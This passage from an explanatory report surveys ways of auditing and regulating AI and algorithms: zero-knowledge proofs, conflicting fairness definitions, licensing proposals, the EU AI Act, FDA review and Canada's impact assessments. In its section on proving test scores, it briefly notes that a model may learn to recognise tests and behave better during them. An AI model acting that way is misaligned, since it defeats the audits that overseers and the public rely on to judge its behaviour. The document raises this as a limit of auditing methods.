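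Proving that a company trained its model as it promised is harder, because training involves many steps. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving the finished model's test score instead. The auditor chooses a measure and a pass mark, and the developer commits to the model. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that. The developer then runs the model on them and proves its score without revealing its weights. For instance, an auditor could use this to compare how well a model predicts texts from two groups of people.

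This order stops the developer from preparing the model for the auditor's questions, but it doesn't help if the model has learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. They added up timings of the components on artificial data, so a complete audit could take longer. They also warn that a certificate is not a general guarantee that a model is safe, since it covers only the stated measure on the auditor's questions.

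A fairness score on one set of test data may not hold for the next set of applicants. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) therefore prove a limit on statistical parity, the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable decision, that doesn't depend on particular data. The proof calculates the largest difference the model could produce from its secret weights and two kinds of summary statistics: how far the groups' averages differ on each input, and how far individuals can lie from their own group's average. This took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters.

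The limit holds for any population that fits the statistics. An employer might take those statistics from a national census, but people who apply to a call centre aren't a cross-section of the country. If the applicants don't fit the statistics, the proof is still mathematically correct but doesn't apply to them. An auditor therefore has to compare the real applicants with the statistics.

### Bias from outside the code

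Each of these proofs concerns a property that somebody thought of and defined. They can't resolve Kim's objection that many causes of bias lie outside the software.

The maker of the hiring tool that marked down employment gaps, for example, could have proved that changing an applicant's gender never changes the score. The proof would cover every possible application, which no black-box test could do, but the tool would still pass 14 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women.

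Kroll and colleagues agree that ignoring a sensitive trait is not enough and sometimes makes matters worse. They describe a social network that treats unusual names as a sign of a fake profile. The assumption works for most users of European descent, who share a fairly small set of names, but in some Native American cultures parents prefer unique names. The software can correct for this only if it takes the user's background into account.

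They discuss two stronger methods, and Kim finds a weakness in each. One is to make some decisions at random. If a hiring tool wrongly rates women as poor candidates, the employer can hire a few low-rated applicants at random, see how they perform and retrain the tool on the results.

Kim replies that this works only if the new results are fair. Supervisors who underrate women will also underrate women hired at random, so the new data will contain the same bias. The same happens if women do worse because colleagues harass them. The employer would have to hide from supervisors which people it had hired at random. If most applicants are unsuitable, most random hires will do badly, which could strengthen the bias. In criminal justice, judges would have to release some defendants at random.

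The other method, from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Two applicants' chances of success may differ no more than the applicants themselves do on a numerical scale. To build the scale, the designer has to decide which qualities count and how to measure them. Kim points out that a measure of "leadership" may come from prejudiced ratings. A man and a woman who are equally good leaders would then look different, and the model could treat them differently without breaking the rule.

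Kim and Kroll and colleagues agree more than this exchange suggests. Kim calls non-discriminatory design by far the preferable practice, and Kroll and colleagues accept that people often have to review fairness after the event. But Kim is right that a proof can't replace that review. A proof covers only the property in its specification, and whoever wrote the specification may not have known that employment gaps were more common among women.

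### Choosing a definition of fairness

Even a designer who has unbiased data and knows exactly how to measure everything has to choose what "fair" means, because some reasonable definitions conflict. Kim's example is a system that predicts who will violate parole in a population where more men than women do.

Suppose that 50 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women would violate parole. The designer gives the system the same precision and true-positive rate for both groups. Its precision is 0.8, which means that 80 per cent of the people it flags as likely violators would violate parole. Its true-positive rate is 0.6, which means that it flags 60 per cent of those who would violate parole.

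| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Would violate parole | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Would not violate parole | 500 | 800 |
| Share of these people wrongly flagged | 15% | 3.75% |

A man who would have kept to the rules is four times as likely as such a woman to be wrongly flagged. The designer didn't choose this. It follows from the other numbers:

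false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

The false-positive rate is 0.6 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.15 for men and 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0375 for women. If both groups have the same precision and true-positive rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must also differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

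The designer could instead require equal false-positive rates. If the system wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the law-abiding women as well, it would flag 120 of them. Only half of the 240 flagged women would then be real violators, compared with 80 per cent of the flagged men, so a parole board could no longer interpret a flag the same way for both. The system would also wrongly flag 90 more women than before without helping any men.

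Statistical parity would require the system to flag equal shares of men and women. If it flagged 375 of each, at most 200 of the women could be real violators, so its precision for women could not exceed 53 per cent.

Kim slightly overstates the conflict by writing that a system meeting one of three definitions (equally accurate predictions, equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates) can't meet either of the others. The second version above has the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate for both sexes, but the designer gives up equal precision to achieve this and so still has to choose between the definitions.

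A zero-knowledge proof could show that a system meets any one of these definitions, but a lawmaker or a court has to choose which one. Kroll and colleagues doubt that designers will get a complete answer in advance. Legislators often keep a law vague because they can't agree on the details or want it to cover cases they haven't foreseen, and judges fill in the details later. A designer should therefore record enough for a court to test the system against a definition specified only after the system was built.

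### Can an employer correct a model after an audit?

Kroll and colleagues had a legal reason for preferring design to later correction, based on the US Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

New Haven held exams to choose new lieutenants and captains for its fire department. Minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and nearly all the promotions would have gone to white firefighters. The city feared a lawsuit over this disparity and threw out the results. Frank Ricci and other firefighters who expected promotion sued.

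American law prohibits employers from treating people differently because of race. It also restricts practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. The Court held that New Haven, in trying to avoid such a disadvantage, had treated people differently because of race. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for the disparity, and the city did not have one.

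Kroll and colleagues inferred that an organisation which finds a disparity in its algorithm's results may not be free to correct it. The Court did not object to the care the city took to design a fair exam, so they concluded that building fairness in from the start is the safest course. If they are right, the call-centre employer could learn from an audit that its tool is biased and still not know whether it may fix the tool.

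Kim considers this a misreading. New Haven harmed identifiable people who had relied on the announced exam. Ricci, who is dyslexic, had paid someone to record the study materials, and another candidate had given up a part-time job to prepare. An employer that changes its scoring rule for future applicants does no comparable harm, because applicants can't reasonably expect hiring criteria never to change, and few will have prepared for a secret formula.

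Two later rulings support Kim. In Buffalo, a white police officer had the top score on a promotion exam, but no post opened until the city was already giving a revised exam. The city let the old list of candidates expire and filled the post from the new one. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 2013, even assuming that the city partly wanted more racially balanced results. In Mount Vernon, New York, a list of firefighters eligible for promotion expired while city lawyers were investigating complaints from minority firefighters. A court ruled in 2010 that employers should be able to examine their own practices without breaking the law by doing so.

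Neither case involved an algorithm, and Buffalo had another good reason to act because its old exam relied on a 30-year-old analysis of the job. Kim still has the better argument about future decisions. If an employer may consider racial fairness when it designs a test, it should presumably be allowed to do so when it designs the next version.

The warning from Kroll and colleagues applies more strongly once people have their results. If the call-centre employer tells 300 applicants that they have passed and then cancels the list because too few are Black, its position looks much like New Haven's. The rulings also leave open whether a corrected model may use race as an input, which some of the technical methods require.

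An employer that publicly commits to a scoring rule gives applicants more reason to rely on it, which makes the rule harder to change later. The employer could avoid this problem by committing to the rule for only one month's applicants at a time. It could then correct the rule for the next month without breaking a promise.

### Where auditors are still needed

Commitments and proofs would have prevented some of the faults in New York's bias audits. If employers had to commit to their hiring data before the audit, nobody could later pick the rows that gave the best ratios. A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing anything about the applicants, that the auditor had calculated the published ratio correctly from the committed data.

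The client that had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split could have committed to those invented figures and used them to prove a perfect ratio. To catch this, an auditor has to compare the data with something outside the system, such as the applications. An employer that claimed exemption from the law would have published no commitment.

Even a simple commitment could have helped expose the Dutch tax office's use of citizenship in its model. If the office had published a commitment to the model's list of indicators each time it ran the model, the data protection authority could have asked in 2017 for those commitments to be opened. The office would have had to reveal that citizenship was on the list or refuse, which would itself have been suspicious. Because there were no commitments, the office was able to deny using nationality, and it did.

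The authority could not have learned anything from the commitment about how harshly staff treated the families they investigated. A reviewer would still have had to talk to the parents to find that out.

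## Requiring permission before deployment

Commitments and proofs help only if someone can make the employer produce them. Under a licensing regime, a system is unlawful until an authority has approved it or its maker, so an employer that produced nothing could not use its tool.

### When neither side can prove its case

Licensing reverses the burden of proof, which matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the call-centre employer tests its tool on 400 women and 400 men, and the tool selects 85 women and 100 men. The impact ratio is 0.85, which is above the usual threshold of 0.8, but the sample is small. The employer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true ratio is above about 0.69, and a critic can be equally confident only that it is below about 1.05.

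The employer may use the tool if the law presumes it is lawful until a regulator shows that the ratio is below 0.8, but not if the employer has to show that the ratio is at least 0.8.

The employer could settle the question with more data, about 4,900 applicants of each sex if the ratio stayed at 0.85. The first rule gives it no reason to run this larger test, and it may prefer not to know the result, whereas the second requires the test before the employer can start using the tool. The second rule will also keep some fair tools off the market because their makers can't find enough applicants to test them on.

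### Tutt's agency for algorithms

The best-known American proposal is *An FDA for Algorithms*, by the lawyer Andrew Tutt (2017). It called for a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale in the United States.

1. Some learned algorithms could do grave harm, for example by driving a car, assisting in surgery or running a power grid.
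2. Even their makers often can't predict or explain their failures. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", and its engineers could only guess why.
3. Buyers can't judge such products for themselves, and courts would correct them too slowly. A court would have to decide what counts as negligence by an algorithm, trace the harm to a cause, and divide the blame between whoever wrote the code, supplied the data and used the result.
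4. Testing before release can prevent many of these harms, and one expert agency would do it better than fifty states or a dozen separate regulators.

He concludes that makers of complex and dangerous algorithms should have to show that their products are safe and effective for their intended use, and that they have taken adequate steps against misuse. Most algorithms would not need approval.

The second and fourth premises seem to conflict, since a test is of limited use if nobody can predict how a system will fail. Tutt's answer is the controlled trial. Doctors don't fully understand how some drugs work, but a large enough trial can still show that patients who take them do better.

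This answer works only if the trial is feasible, and Tutt's sample standards show how much feasibility varies. For hiring tools, he suggests 95 per cent confidence that the tool doesn't underrepresent any protected group by more than 20 per cent. The call-centre employer failed to meet that standard with 800 applicants, but a vendor with many clients could meet it.

For self-driving cars, he suggests requiring 95 per cent confidence that they have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A company whose cars had no fatal accidents would have to drive about 265 million miles to show this (3 ÷ 1.13 × 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to drive that far. The same fleet could meet his other standard, fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles, in about two months if nobody was hurt. An agency that insisted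 on the fatality standard would keep every self-driving car off the road until the tested version was obsolete.

Tutt allows for conditional approval, such as permission to use a driving system only on motorways. Such a condition can limit harm while evidence accumulates, but the agency then learns about the rarest and worst failures after deployment, as an auditor would. Conditions can also make misuse easier to identify. If the Dutch tax office had been licensed to use its system only to choose which benefit applications to check, passing the scores to fraud investigators would clearly have breached the licence, although someone would still have had to discover it.

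### Two drug scandals

Tutt relies heavily on the FDA's history. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a sweet-tasting liquid without testing whether the mixture was toxic. The liquid was a poison used as antifreeze, and it killed over 100 people, mostly children. The next year Congress required companies to submit new drugs for review before selling them.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use abroad. The FDA delayed approval for a year because the evidence was poor, and during that year the drug was found to cause severe birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were born disabled, but only a handful in the United States. The American cases occurred because the law let doctors give patients unapproved drugs as an "experiment", and the company had handed out tens of thousands of doses. Congress then tightened the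 rules on trials.

Tutt concludes that governments should create the agency for algorithms before the first disaster. The first case supports him well, since a simple toxicity test would have saved every victim. The thalidomide case supports him less clearly. The delay protected Americans largely because people in other countries were taking the drug and revealing its effects. If every country had waited, the birth defects would have stayed hidden until somebody ran a better trial. The American victims also show that a strict approval requirement is of little use if companies can avoid it by labeling their sales as research.

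Tutt's analogy also doesn't account for how much more algorithms vary than drugs, both across settings and over time. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, and human bodies are broadly alike. But a hiring tool that is fair to one employer's applicants may be unfair to another's, and its vendor may later retrain it.

### Malgieri and Pasquale's licence

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose licensing AI used in ordinary decisions about people as well as AI that poses physical dangers. High-risk AI would be unlawful until its provider had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

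The maker of the call-centre tool would have to show that the tool keeps applicants' data safe, that it doesn't disadvantage women or minorities, and that its scores predict good work. The maker would also have to explain why brokers' data is an acceptable basis for choosing staff, and how a rejected applicant could get a mistake corrected. Requiring a justification for using brokers' data goes beyond most audits, because it allows an authority to refuse a tool that works as intended.

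Their example is a study in which machine learning detected tiny tremors in the mouse movements of people who had searched the web for information about Parkinson's disease. A health service might get a licence to use this software for early diagnosis. An employer who wanted to avoid hiring people with the disease would not get one, even if the software and its accuracy were the same.

Their case for licensing has four main premises. Fines and lawsuits come late, and a rich company can treat a small fine as a business expense. Money cannot make up for some harms. Withdrawing a popular system can hurt people who have come to depend on it. Developers should have to produce the evidence because they usually have far more resources than regulators.

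The premise about fines also supports bigger fines, as in the model of Gillis and colleagues. Malgieri and Pasquale support the point about dependence with an example from 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and later ChatGPT. They think the authority was right, but many users were distressed. Licensing would reduce this problem but not remove it, because Malgieri and Pasquale want licences to expire unless renewed, and users would be just as upset if an authority refused to renew a chatbot's licence.

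The premise about resources is the most persuasive, but a developer that produces the evidence can also choose flattering tests, as some auditors in New York did when they tested hiring tools on random numbers. An authority would have to specify the tests or repeat some of them. Malgieri and Pasquale are not entirely clear about who would judge the evidence. They write in one place that a provider must "certify" that its system meets the requirements, which would not be a licence in the usual sense, and in another that a public body would evaluate the provider's justification before authorising the system.

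Two of their requirements also conflict. One would forbid employers to collect information they don't need for hiring, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The other would require developers to show that their tools treat ethnic groups equally, which they can't do without knowing which applicants belong to which group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since addressed this by allowing developers and users of AI systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

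### Who checks a system under the AI Act

The AI Act is the closest thing Europe has to a general licensing law, but most high-risk systems don't need permission from anyone outside the company. The law requires a conformity assessment before sale, which the maker can usually do itself. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists CV-sorting and credit-scoring software among the high-risk uses, so the call-centre tool would be covered.

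Springlex (2024) reproduces the original wording of Article 43, which sets out the procedures. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration, courts and critical infrastructure | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
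| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be a notified body or the maker | 2 August 2028 |

When a biometric system needs an outside check and police, immigration or asylum authorities will use it, a public supervisory authority does the check instead of a notified body.

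To assess a hiring tool, the maker checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documents describe. The requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The maker then signs a declaration and registers the tool in an EU database. It must show the documents to an authority on request, but doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval.

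In auditing terms, this is a first-party audit before launch. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, made the same comparison when the Act was still a draft. They welcomed the draft overall but wanted criteria precise enough to verify and stronger safeguards for internal checks. The final Act still requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, which leaves much to the maker's judgment.

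Malgieri and Pasquale call the draft a "timid" version of acting in advance. They object that it covers a fixed list of uses, that makers don't have to publish their justifications, and that it doesn't mention fairness. The last criticism is now partly out of date, because the final Act requires makers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

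The Commission's 2021 proposal justified relying on self-assessment by explaining that expertise in auditing AI was "only now being accumulated". The shortage of expert auditors that critics complain about therefore helped to produce a pre-deployment check that involves no auditors.

Self-assessment is still better than nothing. It forces the maker to write down its design choices, which gives later investigators a record to examine, and a false declaration is easier to punish than a vague failure to be careful. But it can't stop a maker that is dishonest or that overlooks a fault.

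Using a notified body wouldn't solve every problem either, because Article 43 lets the maker choose any of them, much as the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a platform choose its auditor. A notified body known for refusing approval might lose customers, as FTI lost X.

The 2026 amendments didn't extend outside checks. Under the European Union's regulation, a product does not automatically need assessment by a notified body just because it contains high-risk AI. If the law on that product lets the manufacturer rely on official standards instead, the manufacturer may still do so.

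### The postponed timetable

The duties for hiring tools and the other listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few days before, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation amending the Act, postponed them by 16 months. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year and, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, exempted machinery from most of the Act's high-risk provisions.

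The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up their supervisory authorities. Assessment before deployment depends on written criteria, and more than three years after commissioning them, Europe still did not have most of them.

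If the standards are still missing in December 2027, makers of hiring tools will still assess themselves, but with less guidance. Makers of biometric systems will need notified bodies to assess them, unless the Commission issues its own specifications.

Older systems may never need a conformity assessment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its maker substantially modifies it after the deadline. Cooley adds that a vendor may keep selling further copies of the same model as long as the design stays materially unchanged. The call-centre tool's vendor could therefore launch it in November 2027 and sell it for years without an assessment. The vendor would also have a reason not to make major improvements, because they would end the exemption. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether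 or not they are modified.

Some critics think the Act is too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its high-risk duties excessive and the amendments largely cosmetic, since they mostly provided more time. Her criticism is compatible with the complaint that self-assessment is weak, because a company may spend a lot of money on documents that give the public little assurance.

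### General-purpose models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, differently. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. No authority has to approve a model before its release.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict the model's access to the European market. As The Next Web reported that month, it can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has to decide to use these powers, and a model stays available in the meantime.

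The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on one of its models, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise the same tool if a start-up built it on OpenAI's model. Orrick notes that the Office's powers include on-site and remote inspections.

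Under the European Union's regulation, the Commission itself will assess the systems under the AI Office that need an outside check before sale. A public authority would then decide whether those systems could be sold, though the group is small. For AI inside the largest platforms and search engines, the regulation instead makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point. In those audits, EY and BDO gave no opinion on obligations that the Commission was investigating.

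### The FDA's record with medical AI

A licensing authority needs the same expertise as an auditor, but it has the big advantage that an applicant unhappy with its decision can't hire a different authority. Tutt also argues that a central agency could attract better specialists than many small ones. The EU's lawmakers evidently worry about expertise, since in their 2026 regulation they told the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge.

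The FDA is the best test of whether an expert authority can review algorithms before deployment, because it already reviews medical devices that use AI. At its best, it obtains evidence that few algorithm audits provide. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with the disease and about 90 per cent of those without it.

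The great majority of devices are authorised on less evidence through a route known as 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which run the software on data that hospitals have already collected. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a reported prospective study, in which researchers test a device on new patients as they arrive. The summaries of 93 devices did not mention testing at more than one site.

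That last gap matters because a model can learn the peculiarities of one hospital. The same researchers trained models on X-rays from one hospital to detect collapsed lungs, and the models did markedly worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers relied on public summaries, so the FDA may have seen more evidence than they did, but patients and doctors had little way of knowing how good the evidence was.

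A 2025 study by a team including Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled after authorisation, with about 43 per cent of the recalls coming within a year. A recall can mean a minor software correction, and nobody knows how many faulty devices the FDA's review kept off the market. Still, the recalls show that devices need monitoring even after they are approved.

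The FDA's record also suggests that licensing doesn't have to stop innovation. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, a 2017 law review article, warned that the FDA's traditional approach was too rigid for medical algorithms, and recommended that developers disclose more so that hospitals and insurers could help evaluate the algorithms in use. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, so its process clearly hadn't stopped the industry. But it authorised most of them through a route that requires little new clinical evidence. A regulator that required a trial like IDx-DR's for every device would probably have authorised far fewer.

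### Models that change after approval

A licence covers the system the authority examined. If the authority has licensed 200 hiring tools and each vendor retrains its tool every month, it will get 2,400 new versions a year. It can review them all, which would take a very large staff, or forbid changes, which would leave known faults in place. If it ignores the changes, the tools in use will soon differ from the ones it licensed.

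The FDA has a partial solution, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. When a maker applies, it can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results it will accept. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning. Changes that the maker planned and documented in the first assessment don't require another one.

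The vendor of the call-centre tool could commit in advance to retraining it every month on new applicants, and to releasing the new version only if every impact ratio stayed above 0.8 on a fixed set of test cases. This would catch a version that had become biased against a group in the test. An authority would still need to audit some of the updates, because the vendor would be doing the checking and the test would miss any new kind of fault that nobody had included in the plan.

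Approved plans work best for devices with a narrow purpose. The FDA can define what it means for IDx-DR to get better at finding eye disease, but nobody can list in advance everything a new version of a general-purpose chatbot might do.

### Delay, barriers to entry and capture

Checking systems before deployment always delays useful ones, and under licensing the delay can grow. If an authority receives 50 applications a month and can review only 40, it will have 120 waiting after a year, and a new applicant will wait three months for a review to begin. The authority can shorten the wait by hiring more reviewers or, at less expense, by lowering its standards.

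A licensing authority can also stop working. Tutt praised the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices American lenders, as the model for the structure of the agency he proposed. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, appointed by a new administration, ordered staff to stop nearly all their work. Companies escape punishment when an agency that punishes misconduct stops working, but if a licensing agency stopped, nobody could lawfully release a new product unless the law treated the agency's failure to respond as approval.

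Licensing costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest financing the authority through application fees, and mention the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. The full fee for a new drug with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. A fee of that size could put a start-up out of business but would be negligible for a large technology company.

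They propose starting with the largest companies, for example those whose systems affect more than a million people. This would protect small competitors, but a company's size is a poor measure of the harm it can do. They acknowledge that a start-up that scores students or sorts people by their faces may do serious harm, so they prefer lighter duties for small firms to complete exemptions. An authority could also charge fees in proportion to revenue, which would make it easier for small firms to apply while still requiring evidence from every company.

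Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. A licensing authority is at risk because it works with the same few applicants for years and may depend on their fees. Established companies can also gain from strict rules that keep out rivals. Tutt replies that state legislatures are at least as easy to capture, and that splitting authority among many bodies leads to confusion and inaction. He also cites an argument that two agencies with overlapping powers are harder to capture than one.

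These replies show that licensing is no more vulnerable to capture than other forms of public regulation. Publicity would do more to reduce the risk. Malgieri and Pasquale want the developer's justification, or a summary of it, to be open to public scrutiny. Outsiders could then challenge a bad approval, as researchers challenged New York's bias audits. Capture is also a weak reason to prefer private audits, since platforms under the DSA choose and pay their auditors.

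In the United States, companies might also argue that requiring a licence to release software violates their right to free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare such licences to parade permits, which restrict expression to keep the streets safe. They cite a 2021 ruling against the face-recognition company Clearview AI, in which an Illinois court applied a moderately strict test to a privacy law instead of the strictest one. But that law required companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data. A law that required official permission before releasing a chatbot might face a stricter test.

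### Two American proposals from late 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the bill, outside evaluators of AI models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

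The bill puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas licensing would put it on the developer. METR's October review shows how much this could matter. METR thought the risk from misalignment was probably low but found that Anthropic's report couldn't confidently rule it out. If Anthropic had needed to confidently rule out that risk to get a licence, it would have failed on this evidence. Under the bill, the government could not have blocked Anthropic's models, because nobody had shown that a catastrophe was imminent.

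It is reasonable to make the government prove its case to a judge, because officials could try to block models from companies they dislike, and a court could stop them. But "imminent" is a demanding standard for a risk that experts can't yet measure well. A court might see convincing proof only when it was too late to act. Congress could keep court review but lower the standard, for instance by letting the government suspend a model when its developer can't answer specific evidence of danger.

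On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman had asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Like a licence, an agreement among laboratories would put the burden of proof on developers, but it would not bind a company that refused to join. Someone outside the laboratories would also need to judge whether safeguards were adequate.

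They would need a way to measure ability as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. If it gave every word a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on a model's ability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

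The measure takes little computation and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a model's answers. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he doubted that the measure would work. He argues in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Laboratories could also respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A model could then become much better at hacking or research without getting better at predicting text.

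The amount of computing used in training, which some laws use as a threshold, has a similar weakness. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A licensing law with the same threshold could have allowed the release of those models without a review.

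## Assessing impacts before a system is used

A government that doesn't want to license algorithms can still require organisations to assess an algorithm's likely impacts before using it. The organisation then usually decides for itself whether to go ahead. An impact assessment avoids waiting for a licence and happens early enough to prevent harm, but nobody outside the organisation has to agree with its conclusions.

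Impact assessments come from environmental law. Since 1970 an American statute has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the statute requires the study but doesn't oblige an agency to choose the least harmful option. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the law professor Andrew Selbst (2021) recounts how governments have since copied the method for privacy, human rights and police technology. He thinks the method suits algorithms because their social effects are hard to measure, the companies that could measure them have little reason to, and the public can't get the information any other way.

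### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has used a scored impact assessment since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and publish an assessment before using an automated decision system. Departments complete it by filling in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk.

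| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Why the department wants to automate, and whom it serves | 10 | 22 |
| System | What the system can do and who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and keeps learning in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | What kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
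| Data | Where the data come from and whether they are personal | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people or giving them a way to appeal. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, it may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum 169 points, puts the system in one of four levels.

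| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The software | Nobody |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The software | Nobody |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

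The last two columns, and the number of experts at Level IV, follow the directive as it stood in 2019. The Government of Canada (2025) still requires peer review from Level II up. At Level IV the assessment becomes a kind of licence, because the department can't proceed without the ministers' permission.

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch to check that the answers describe the system it built. It must then update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system changes.

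One published assessment covers a machine-learning system that sorts work on Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the system 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation. The mitigation score is too low for a deduction, so the final score stays at 30. This is about 18 per cent of the current maximum, or 24 per cent of the 126 points available in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 version of the questionnaire. Both percentages put the system in Level I, which requires neither peer review nor notice to claimants.

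The low score may be reasonable. Officers recalculate a claim when the claimant asks about it, which limits the harm if the software has given the claim too low a priority. But a claimant who doesn't know about the software may not realise there is a reason to ask.

### How the scoring can go wrong

Under the tool's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose a system should score 50 points, which is 30 per cent and puts it in Level II. If the department doesn't know the answers that account for ten of those points, the score falls to 40, or 24 per cent, and the system no longer needs peer review. A system ought to get more scrutiny when the department knows less about it.

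The deduction for mitigation also creates a sharp threshold. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent and belongs in Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 45 per cent, and the 2019 rules then allow the software to make the final decision without a person. With 61 points, the department gets no deduction.

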